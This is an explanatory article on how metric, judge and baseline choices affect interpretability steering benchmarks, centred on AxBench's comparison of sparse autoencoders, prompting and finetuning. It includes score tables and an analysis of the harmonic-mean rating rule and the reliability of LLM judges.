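# How metric and baseline choices affect the results of interpretability benchmarks

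## What do steering benchmarks measure, and what did AxBench report?

An interpretability benchmark is a standard test for methods that read or control what happens inside a language model. It runs several methods on the same tasks under the same conditions and scores each one. A score means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, which is a simpler or better established way of doing the same job, such as writing an instruction into the prompt. A steering benchmark tests methods for control. Each method receives a concept, such as baseball, and alters the model while the model writes. The benchmark then measures whether the concept appears in the text and whether the text is still a usable answer.

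Much of the current argument about steering benchmarks goes back to a result in *AxBench*, which was posted in January 2025 and published at ICML later that year. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, with prompting, finetuning and several simpler techniques. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were "not competitive" at either steering or detecting concepts. Other groups quickly began using the benchmark. For example, Wang, Hu and colleagues used it in an ICLR 2026 paper to measure how well 90 sparse autoencoders steer.

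### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called its activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the activations as a stream that each layer reads from and writes back to. A change to an activation at layer 10 therefore reaches later layers and can alter the next word.

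A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that it is somewhat contested. Suppose that a direction *w* represents baseball. In concept detection, a researcher projects an activation *h* onto *w* to get a number that should be high when the text is about baseball. In steering, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*w* while the model generates text, where α sets the steering strength, and the model should start to write about baseball.

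Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that steering takes little compute and needs no finetuning, but that the same vector for a concept can work on one sample and fail on another. A few striking examples are therefore poor evidence for a steering method. Evaluating a method requires averages over many concepts and texts.

Supervised methods learn the direction *w* from labelled examples. The simplest, DiffMean, computes *w* as the mean activation on texts that contain the concept minus the mean on texts that do not. To use it, a researcher must name the concept beforehand and collect texts for it.

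### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Unsupervised methods look for directions without using concept labels. The most studied is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE tries to separate these concepts by expressing each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.

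A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z* = σ(*xE* + *b*), and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *zD* + *c*. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c* to keep the error between *x* and *x̂* small, with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in *z*. In Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that AxBench used, σ keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature. The encoder detects the feature, and researchers steer by adding the direction given by the feature's row in *D*.

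Training an SAE does not label its features. When there are thousands of features, another language model labels them afterwards by writing a short description of what seems to activate each one. Neuronpedia, a public website, collects these labels for Gemma Scope. A steering benchmark needs such a label, or some substitute, to choose which SAE feature represents the concept being tested. If the label is wrong, the SAE gets a low score because the chosen feature never represented that concept.

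### How AxBench works

The lay summary of *AxBench* sorts the ways of controlling a model into three families: writing prompts, retraining the model on new examples, and changing what happens in its hidden layers. Before 2025, each had its own demonstrations, but nobody had put all three through the same test.

The preprint *AxBench* (2025) uses two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, because pretrained SAEs already existed for them. It covers layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each of these four sites has 500 concepts, sampled from Neuronpedia's list of SAE labels. For each concept, a language model writes 144 training examples, some with the concept and some without, and about 72 more to test detection.

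AxBench then compares twelve methods on steering, including DiffMean and ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which the paper introduces. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction *w* for both detection and steering. In training, it scores each token by projecting the activation onto *w* and setting negative results to zero. It then averages the *k* highest scores in the text, multiplies *w* by that average, and adds the resulting vector to the activations. The training objective rewards a *w* that makes the example responses more probable when this vector is added, and penalises any score on tokens outside the top *k* to keep scores low where the concept is absent.

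Four more methods produce a direction in other ways:

- The linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled tokens whether the concept is present, with no regard to what happens when someone adds its direction back into the model.
- The supervised steering vector (SSV) does the reverse. It learns whatever vector makes the concept-bearing responses most probable.
- PCA takes the main direction of variation among the activations.
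- LAT, or linear artificial tomography, takes the main direction of variation among differences between activations.

AxBench tests two versions of the SAE method. The plain version steers with the feature whose label matches the concept. The second version, SAE-A, uses the 144 training examples to choose the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it.

The remaining four are baselines from ordinary practice. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the benchmark places it before the user's request. Full finetuning (SFT) updates all of the model's weights on responses that contain the concept. LoRA trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoReFT trains a low-rank edit to the activations. AxBench counts LoReFT as a finetuning baseline, even though it changes representations as the steering methods do. So although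 "representation steering" lost to "finetuning", the strongest finetuning entry also works on representations.

To test steering on a concept, AxBench takes 10 unrelated instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for chat models. The steered model answers each instruction in up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering factors, which gives 140 texts per concept for each method. To get the steering strength α, the benchmark multiplies the factor by the largest activation recorded for that concept, so a factor of 1 steers about as strongly as the concept's strongest natural occurrence.

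Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, uses written rubrics to give each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures whether the answer incorporates the concept, the instruct score whether it responds to the request, and the fluency score whether it reads as correct English. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

AxBench uses five of the 10 instructions to choose the steering factor. For each pair of method and concept, it picks the factor with the highest overall score on those five and reports that factor's score on the other five. Prompting and finetuning have no factor to choose, so AxBench evaluates them only on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features and GPT-4o as the judge, but both details differ from the AxBench protocol.

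### What the scores were

The table gives the mean overall score at each site, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column gives each method's average win rate against the SAE, which is the share of concepts on which the method scored higher, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
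| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| SFT | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
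| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

On average, prompting scores more than five times as high as the plain SAE, a gap large enough to be clear without a significance test. ReFT-r1 scores more than three times as high as the SAE, and even DiffMean, which only subtracts one mean from another, scores 45% higher.

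The averages combine two models with different results, though. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT score almost the same across the two sites (0.715 and 0.712), and LoReFT is slightly ahead at layer 10. Prompting wins the overall comparison because its score rises to about 1.07 on the larger model, where LoReFT reaches only 0.77. The SAE scores 0.164 on the smaller model and 0.166 on the larger, so the gap between prompting and the SAE grows from about 0.55 to about 0.91 entirely because prompting scores higher. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The larger model is presumably better at following them.

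The prompting scores also give a rough estimate of the noise. A prompt does not act on a particular layer, so the 0.033 difference between the two prompting scores for Gemma-2-2B can only come from the different concepts used at the two sites and from chance in the writing and judging. The SAE's two scores on the same model differ by 0.026, so I would not conclude that layer 10 suits SAEs better than layer 20. DiffMean's fall from 0.297 to 0.178 on that model, and ReFT-r1's fall from 0.630 to 0.401 between the two layers of the larger model, are much bigger and probably not just noise.

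### The win rates

The preprint reports win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean in its text, but 81.8% and 58.7% in its table. The table is more reliable because its averages match the four site figures beside them. The 88.0% in the text cannot be an average of the ReFT-r1 site figures, since the highest of those is 85.2%. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier set of runs. The ranking is the same with either set.

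Ties matter more for interpreting this column. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, SSV has a mean score of 0.001, so it can have scored above zero on only a few of the 500 concepts, yet its win rate is 32.0%. A method that scores zero cannot beat another, so nearly all of that 32.0% must be half-credit for ties in which both SSV and the SAE scored zero. SAE steering therefore scored zero on more than 60% of the concepts at that layer.

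DiffMean's 58.7% win rate over the SAE understates its advantage in the comparisons where the two methods differed. Ties pull every win rate towards 50%, and a large share of these comparisons were probably ties at zero. If so, neither method steered the model at all on many of these concepts.

### What the authors concluded, and what they conceded

Wu and colleagues concluded that representation steering remains far behind simple prompting and finetuning, even with as many directions as an SAE provides. ReFT-r1 narrowed the gap, which they took as a sign that learning detection and steering jointly may be the way forward. They also credited SAEs with an advantage that the scores do not reflect, which is that an SAE can be trained without specifying the concepts in advance, while a supervised method needs a name and a dataset for each. But new concepts can be added to a supervised method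 without retraining the rest, and Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code page puts the price of the data at under one cent per concept.

AxBench's most important caveat is that its concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labelling, which it describes as often skewed towards single tokens and missing more abstract content. AxBench attributes the poor performance of SAEs at least partly to this labelling and raises the question of whether better labels would improve the scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the SAE's low score is due to the directions it learned and how much to the descriptions another model wrote for them. SAE-A, which ignores the label and uses data to choose the feature, did no better. That result doesn't settle the question, because SAE-A chooses the feature that best *detects* the concept, and AxBench concludes that better classification does not directly lead to better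 steering.

AxBench also has some narrower limits. Full finetuning ran on only 20 concepts per site, and only on Gemma-2-2B, because it takes so much compute. Its score of 0.676 is therefore not directly comparable to the others in the column. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, although AxBench steers the instruction-tuned model, because no others existed at the time. Gemma-2-9B was the largest model AxBench could use because the list of SAE concepts for the 27-billion-parameter version was not public.

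### Gap, order, or neither

AxBench involves several decisions: which model judges the texts, how three ratings are combined into one score, how strongly the model is steered, which concepts are included, which feature represents each concept, and which baselines are compared. Almost any of these could have been made differently, but that is true of every benchmark and doesn't by itself undermine the result. For each decision, it is useful to ask whether a reasonable alternative would change the size of the gap between methods, their order, or neither.

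Ranking AxBench's twelve methods by average win rate instead of average score leaves their order unchanged but changes the gaps between them. LoRA leads ReFT-r1 by 0.615 to 0.543 on average score, but only by 82.5% to 81.8% on win rate. Switching from SAE to SAE-A barely changed the score, from 0.165 to 0.157, and the SAE stayed between DiffMean and LAT.

A different rule for choosing features raised the SAE score much more. In a later entry on Stanford NLP's AxBench leaderboard, Arad and colleagues filtered the SAE features before steering with them. Their filtered SAE averages 0.508 on the two Gemma-2-9B sites, compared with 0.166 for the original SAE. That is above DiffMean (0.240) and just below ReFT-r1 (0.516), but still less than half the score for prompting on the same sites.

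## How does averaging three ratings decide the ranking?

AxBench combines each answer's concept rating *c*, instruct rating *i* and fluency rating *f* with the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any of the three ratings is 0

One low rating lowers a harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Some other ways of combining the ratings would give a different ranking.

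### Five possible scores

Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, so an answer's three ratings can combine in 27 ways. Nineteen of these combinations include a zero, which makes the score 0. The other eight give only four different scores (1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), so no answer can score between 0 and 1.

The table compares the harmonic mean with two alternatives, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the minimum (the lowest of the three ratings).

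| Concept, instruct, fluency | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When no rating is zero, the harmonic and arithmetic means differ by at most 0.17. When one rating is zero, they can differ by up to 1.33, so almost all of the practical difference between them comes from the zeros. The minimum gives a zero to exactly the same answers as the harmonic mean, but it depends only on the lowest rating.

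The harmonic mean also makes some steps on the rating scale worth more than others. If the other two ratings are positive, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds between 1 and 1.5 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds between 0.2 and 0.5. A judge's mistakes between 0 and 1 therefore change the score more than mistakes between 1 and 2.

### How many answers scored above zero

An answer with no zero among its three ratings scores between 1 and 2, and any other answer scores 0. If a share *p* of a method's answers have no zero rating, the method's mean score *m* lies between *p* and 2*p*, so *p* lies between *m*/2 and *m*. The plain SAE averages 0.165, so only about 8% to 17% of its answers had no zero rating.

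These bounds also show that the five leading methods would still rank above the other seven if AxBench had counted the answers that scored above zero instead of averaging their scores. ReFT-r1 has the lowest average of the five, 0.543, so at least 27% of its answers scored above zero. DiffMean has the highest average of the other seven, 0.239, so at most 24% of its answers did.

Counting successes instead of averaging ratings could change the order within each group. DiffMean's success rate is between 12% and 24%, and the SAE's is between 8% and 17%. Because these ranges overlap, the SAE may have succeeded as often as DiffMean but received lower ratings when it did.

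### Averaging before or after

AxBench calculates the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages the results. Averaging each rating across answers first and then taking one harmonic mean can give a very different number.

Suppose half of a method's answers are rated (2, 2, 0) for concept, instruct and fluency, and the other half are rated (0, 2, 2). Every answer has a zero rating, so the mean of the harmonic means is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1, 2, 1), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. A second method whose answers are all rated (1, 2, 1) scores 1.2 whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers.

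The first method never expresses the concept in readable text, so 0 is a more accurate score for it than 1.2. Averaging the ratings first hides this, because good concept ratings on some answers make up for bad ones on others. The example also shows that an overall score can't be calculated from average ratings alone. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with the same set of concepts, and specifies that the formula is applied to each response before averaging.

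### The case for the harmonic mean

With an arithmetic mean, a steering method could get a respectable score without having any effect. An unsteered model usually gives a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't mention the concept. If that answer is rated (0, 2, 2), it averages 1.33, the same as a steered answer rated (1, 1, 2) and higher than one rated (1, 1, 1).

Wu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked the judge for a single rating of the whole answer. The judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction, so they ask for the ratings separately. They include fluency because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person.

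With the harmonic mean, an incoherent answer scores 0 even if it is full of baseball words. That seems right if the purpose of steering is to produce usable text. Taking the minimum rating would have the same advantage, but it would score (1, 2, 2) the same as (1, 1, 1).

### The case against it

A score of 0 doesn't show what went wrong. In the sample outputs in *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 fails in two different ways when asked to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. At a steering factor of 0.2, the model compares natural selection to children in a playground and starts a normal explanation. The judge rates this output (0, 2, 1) because the concept is missing. At a factor of 1.2, the model writes about sunshine, laughter and picnics and never discusses natural selection.

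The paper gives the same ratings for the second answer, although its heading describes the answer as fluent but irrelevant. This may be a copying mistake. Ratings of (2, 0, 2) would fit the text better, but the overall score would still be 0. The overall score doesn't show that one answer needed stronger steering and the other needed weaker steering.

How a method fails can matter a lot when conditions change. Yang and colleagues measured how steering on Gemma-2-2B carries over from English instructions to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. DiffMean's improvement in overall score over the unsteered model fell from 0.219 to 0.101, but its improvement in concept rating fell only from 0.314 to 0.309. The loss in instruct rating grew from 0.265 to 0.606, and the loss in fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. The direction still introduced the concept in the other languages but damaged the text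 more, and a reader who saw only the overall score could wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

The harmonic mean also discards partial success when any rating is 0. An answer rated (2, 2, 0) gets the same score as one rated (0, 0, 0), even though the first might become usable with slightly weaker steering. An answer rated (0, 2, 2) also scores 0, so a method that fails to introduce the concept scores no lower if it also ruins the text. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of side effects for methods that score 0 on most answers, as the SAE does.

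### Would another rule change the order?

Using the minimum rating instead of the harmonic mean would probably change little in the main comparisons. For any answer without a zero, the harmonic mean is between 1 and 1.5 times the minimum, so a method's average minimum is at least two-thirds of its overall score and at most equal to it. For the four-site averages from AxBench, the average minimum would be 0.60 to 0.89 for prompting, 0.36 to 0.54 for ReFT-r1, 0.16 to 0.24 for DiffMean and 0.11 to 0.17 for the SAE. Prompting would stay ahead of ReFT-r1, and ReFT-r1 ahead of DiffMean and the SAE.

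DiffMean and the SAE could swap ranks only in the extreme case where nearly all of DiffMean's successful answers had one rating of 1 and two of 2, and nearly all of the SAE's had three equal ratings. Prompting and LoReFT have closer scores and could swap more easily, as could the SAE and LAT.

The arithmetic mean is harder to check, because answers that the harmonic mean sets to zero can still have a positive arithmetic mean. *AxBench* shows the average of each rating in a chart but doesn't print the values, so the arithmetic mean can't be recalculated exactly from the paper. It can't be worked out from the overall scores either, because at least 83% of the SAE's answers scored 0, and each of those could have an arithmetic mean anywhere from 0 to 1.33.

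Yang and colleagues report how much each method changes each rating relative to the unsteered model, for 50 text concepts with 20 English instructions each. They steer at layer 20 of both Gemma models and use gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Averaging the changes in the three ratings gives the change in their arithmetic mean. The tables don't include the ratings of individual answers, which are needed to calculate the minimum.

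The table below includes two methods that were not in the original comparison. A-PSR learns a steering direction at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. The random control applies DiffMean after shuffling the labels, so its direction is unrelated to the concept.

| Method | 2B: change in overall score | 2B: change in arithmetic mean | 9B: change in overall score | 9B: change in arithmetic mean |
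|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 0.253 | 1.180 | 0.369 |
| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.250 | 0.917 | 0.235 |
| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.277 | 1.028 | 0.335 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.249 | 0.690 | 0.176 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.053 | 0.576 | 0.038 |
| SSV | 0.359 | −0.061 | 0.057 | −0.253 |
| DiffMean | 0.219 | −0.070 | 0.346 | −0.020 |
| Probe | 0.086 | −0.041 | 0.212 | −0.025 |
| PCA | 0.082 | −0.122 | 0.096 | −0.056 |
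| SAE | 0.074 | −0.041 | 0.079 | −0.112 |
| SAE-A | 0.059 | −0.087 | 0.068 | −0.070 |
| LAT | 0.053 | −0.182 | 0.106 | −0.079 |
| Random control | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.027 | −0.003 |

Prompting, LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1 rank above the SAE on both models under both rules. On the smaller model, prompting moves from third place to first under the arithmetic mean because it lowers the other ratings less than A-PSR or LoReFT do.

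The averaging rule changes the order of DiffMean and the SAE on Gemma-2-2B but not on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean raises the concept rating by 0.314 but lowers the instruct and fluency ratings by 0.265 and 0.260. The SAE raises the concept rating by 0.158 and lowers the other two by 0.152 and 0.128. DiffMean is well ahead on overall score, but the SAE is slightly ahead on the arithmetic mean because it changes all three ratings less. On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean is ahead under both rules.

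I don't think the reversal is evidence that the SAE steers better. Under the arithmetic mean, the random control beats both methods on both models, as well as the probe, PCA, LAT, SSV and SAE-A. A rule that ranks a meaningless direction above all of these methods mostly measures how little each method disturbs the model. The steering factors were also chosen to maximise the harmonic mean, and using the arithmetic mean throughout would probably lead to weaker ones.

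The gaps are smaller under the arithmetic mean partly because scores have less room to rise. An unsteered answer rated (0, 2, 2) can gain 2 points under the harmonic mean but only 0.67 under the arithmetic mean. On the larger model, the gap between prompting and the SAE is 0.949 points under the harmonic mean and 0.447 under the arithmetic mean, or about 47% and 67% of those possible gains.

### Keeping the concept and the cost apart

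Researchers can avoid some of these problems by plotting a trade-off curve instead of combining everything into one number. The curve shows the concept score on one axis and a measure of quality or damage on the other, with one point for each steering factor. One method clearly beats another if it has a higher concept score at the same level of quality or damage.

*AxBench* plots concept score against instruct score as the steering factor varies. Stronger steering lowers the instruct score for every method. As the factor increases, the concept score rises and then falls at the earlier layers, but mostly keeps rising at the later ones. ReFT-r1 has the highest concept score of the steering methods at any given instruct score, so it leads them regardless of how those two average scores are weighted. The curves leave out fluency, though, and prompting and finetuning have no steering factor to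 vary.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) plot the concept score against quality, which they define as the harmonic mean of the instruct and fluency ratings. They use this plot to evaluate Mancelle-3B, a language model they pretrained with a separate input for control signals, on 100 of the benchmark's concepts at 12 steering strengths. The plot shows an answer rated (0, 2, 2) as a failure to steer with no loss of quality, and one rated (2, 2, 0) as successful steering that reduced quality to zero.

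Reporting concept and quality scores separately distinguishes two kinds of shortfall that a single overall score would mix. DiffMean, applied to the comparable model Pythia-2.8B, gets close to Mancelle-3B's concept scores only at steering strengths where its output quality has collapsed. Mancelle-3B reaches concept scores similar to those of prompting on two more extensively trained models, but its output quality is lower.

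When Castillo and colleagues test whether an attacker can undo the steering, they leave out the instruct rating and attack each method at the strength with the highest harmonic mean of concept and fluency. An answer rated (2, 0, 2), which is fluent and on the concept but ignores the question, scores 2 under this rule and 0 when the instruct rating is counted. The best strength for a method can therefore depend on which ratings are included, even within one paper.

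### Measuring more kinds of damage

Instruct and fluency ratings capture only some of the ways steering can damage a model. A steered model might write fluently about the right topic but become worse at arithmetic or more likely to answer harmful requests. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, to measure such effects, and used it to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

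One metric is the concept rating, which they call concept expression, and eleven measure side effects:

- the instruct and fluency ratings
- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH) and compliance with instructions that a program can check (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two measures of social bias (BBQ)
- how often the model gives unsafe responses to harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones (JailbreakBench)

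The last three metrics measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The tests that need fewer resources cover all 500 concepts, and the others cover 50.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues calculate how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered one, as a fraction of the metric's range. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven results. A value of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by 10% of their range on average. They plot this composite against concept expression for every method and steering factor.

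No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more composite damage. For example, A-PSR, which beats prompting on overall score in the table above, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. More generally, stronger steering caused more damage, and methods that train the intervention tended to have better trade-offs than those that take a direction from activation statistics or a pretrained SAE.

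Averaging eleven metrics with equal weights is debatable, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any method at any strength had both higher concept expression and a lower composite side effect than prompting. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did so for 99.83% of the sets on the smaller model and 99.92% on the larger. When they favoured sets that depend on only a few metrics, these figures fell to 88.61% and 92.07%.

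This is good evidence that no tested method beats prompting on both axes, at least for these two models and this set of side effects, but it doesn't show that prompting beats all the others. A-PSR produces more of the concept but does more damage, so whether it is better than prompting depends on how much damage the user can accept. No method could easily beat an unsteered model on both axes either, because its side effect is zero.

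Like the overall score, the composite score hides which metric got worse. Yang and colleagues found that the methods rank differently depending on which side effect is measured, especially on the smaller model. The false refusal rate correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the other metrics, and some steering methods did better than prompting on individual capabilities. At low strengths, steering sometimes improved a metric. For example, some directions raised MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Such a gain can offset a loss elsewhere in the composite, so a value near zero does not guarantee that the model is unharmed.

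## Can a language-model judge score steered text reliably?

AxBench computes all its overall scores from ratings by a language model, gpt-4o-mini. If the judge makes mistakes equally often for every method, the scores become less precise but the ranking tends to stay the same. The ranking can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's answers than on another's.

### The three judge prompts

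For each answer, *AxBench* sends the judge three prompts, one for each rating. The table shows what each prompt contains and how it defines the scale.

| Rating | Shown besides the answer | To be ignored | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept | Grammar, logical coherence | Absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fuller, with more natural integration |
| Instruct | The instruction | Grammar, coherence, informativeness | Unrelated | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
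| Fluency | Nothing | Completeness, relevance, informativeness | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

The instruct rating only measures whether the answer is on the right topic. An answer that explains natural selection wrongly can still get a 2, so a steering method could make a model less accurate without losing any points.

All three prompts ask for a short explanation before the rating. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the judge can use the references or errors listed in the explanation when it gives the rating. An explanation written after the rating could only justify a number the judge had already given.

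With separate prompts, the judge is less likely to overlook a missing concept than with the single combined rating that Wu and colleagues rejected. But a usable answer now gets three ratings, and a wrong 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. If each rating were wrongly 0 in 5% of cases, independently of the others, about 14% of usable answers would score 0.

### Where mistakes can enter

AxBench stops every answer at 128 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. The fluency prompt includes an instruction to ignore completeness, but the judge may still count a cut-off ending as an error. The limit can also lower the concept score. If a model steered toward baseball would first have mentioned it in the third paragraph, after the cutoff, the judge rates the concept 0. Methods that introduce the concept in the first sentence avoid this risk.

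The prompts describe the three levels in words, without sample answers, so the judge has to decide how faint a reference can be before it counts as absent. That decision has the largest effect on the overall score. The concept prompt is also somewhat inconsistent, because the judge is supposed to ignore grammar and coherence but give a 2 only when the concept is integrated naturally. Clumsy text can therefore lose points for both concept and fluency.

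Chance also adds error to the scores. AxBench samples the steered model's answers at temperature 1.0, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a second run would produce different texts. A judge that samples its ratings adds more randomness. Yang and colleagues set their judge's temperature to 0, so it always chooses the most probable token. Its ratings of a given text then hardly vary between runs, but it will also repeat any mistake it makes on that text.

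The last risk comes from using one model for several jobs. In AxBench, gpt-4o-mini writes the training examples and the instructions for the prompting baseline, then judges the results. Supervised methods such as ReFT-r1 learn from those examples how gpt-4o-mini expresses a concept, but the plain SAE is not trained on them. If the judge gives higher scores to text that expresses a concept the way gpt-4o-mini does, the supervised methods have an unfair advantage.

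### How large would the mistakes have to be?

A simple model shows the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose that a share *p* of a method's answers deserve a score above zero. The judge wrongly gives zero to a share *b* of these, and wrongly gives a positive score to a share *a* of the rest. The share with a positive score is then:

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

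If the judge's error rates *a* and *b* are the same for two methods, the measured gap between the methods is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Their order stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. For example, with both error rates at 10%, true success rates of 60% and 10% would appear as 58% and 18%. The errors make a weak method look better than it is because most of its answers should score zero, and a mistake can only raise those scores.

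If a judge's error rates differ between two steering methods, its scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the methods truly succeed on 15% and 12% of answers. If the judge misses 30% of the first method's successes and makes no other errors, the measured success rates are 10.5% and 12%.

AxBench scores enough answers to average out most of the random error. At each site, a method's mean score covers 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 concepts. Scores run from 0 to 2, so their standard deviation is at most 1. Independent rating errors therefore contribute at most 1/√2500 = 0.02 to the standard error of a site mean, and at most 0.01 to that of the four-site average. DiffMean's average lead of 0.074 over the SAE is too large to be noise of this kind, but the 0.008 difference between the SAE and SAE-A could be.

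Scoring more answers does not reduce a judge's bias against one method, but the bias needed to explain a gap can be calculated. A wrong zero lowers a method's score on one answer by at most 2 points. For wrong zeros alone to account for the average gap of 0.729 between prompting and the SAE, the judge would have to give them to at least 36% of the SAE's answers and to none of prompting's. The same calculation gives 19% for the SAE's gap with ReFT-r1 and just under 4% for its gap with DiffMean. Reading a few dozen outputs would easily reveal an error rate of 36% but could miss one of 4%, so judge bias is a much more plausible explanation for DiffMean's lead over the SAE than for prompting's.

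### A check with five raters

Yang and colleagues cite a human study from AxBench to support using the same judge. Five people each scored 30 steered answers from six methods applied to Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the judge and the people, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. They conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

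The numbers support that conclusion, but the standard is fairly low. Suppose each person's rating is a shared human opinion plus an independent error. One person's ratings would then correlate with the shared opinion at √0.57, or about 0.75, and the judge's ratings would correlate with it at 0.58/√0.57, or about 0.77. The average of five people's ratings would correlate with it at 0.93. The judge is therefore roughly as good as one human rater and clearly worse than a small panel.

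The sample was also small. If the five people all rated the same 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. Even with 150 different answers, it would run from 0.46 to 0.68. The people must have rated at least some of the same answers, because a correlation among them can't be calculated otherwise.

More basically, a correlation across all answers is a poor test for bias against one method. Suppose the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the judge rates one of the six methods 0.3 points too low, and people rate that method's answers about average. The correlation would fall only from 0.58 to 0.57, even though 0.3 points is about four times DiffMean's lead over the SAE.

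A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is uniformly too strict, because subtracting a constant from every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. On a three-point scale, however, a stricter judge may turn many ratings of 1 into 0. To find either problem, researchers need to compare average human and judge ratings separately for each method.

### A larger check with 23 raters

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, made that comparison for four steering methods and an unsteered model. Their method, CCS, starts from a difference of means and filters out directions along which other concepts also vary. The other three are CAA, a version of PCA, and Linear-AcT. CAA is a plain difference of means, like DiffMean, and Linear-AcT fits a map that moves activations without the concept towards those with it. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,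 an open model from Alibaba, using the three AxBench prompts.

The study used ten AxBench concepts with six instructions each, which gave 300 answers from the five methods. Four were excluded because calls to the judge failed. Twenty-three people rated 17 or 18 answers each, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated fluency first, then saw the instruction, and finally the concept, and they could not change earlier ratings. Two test answers with obvious ratings, such as one that repeats the same sentence three times, were used to screen out careless raters.

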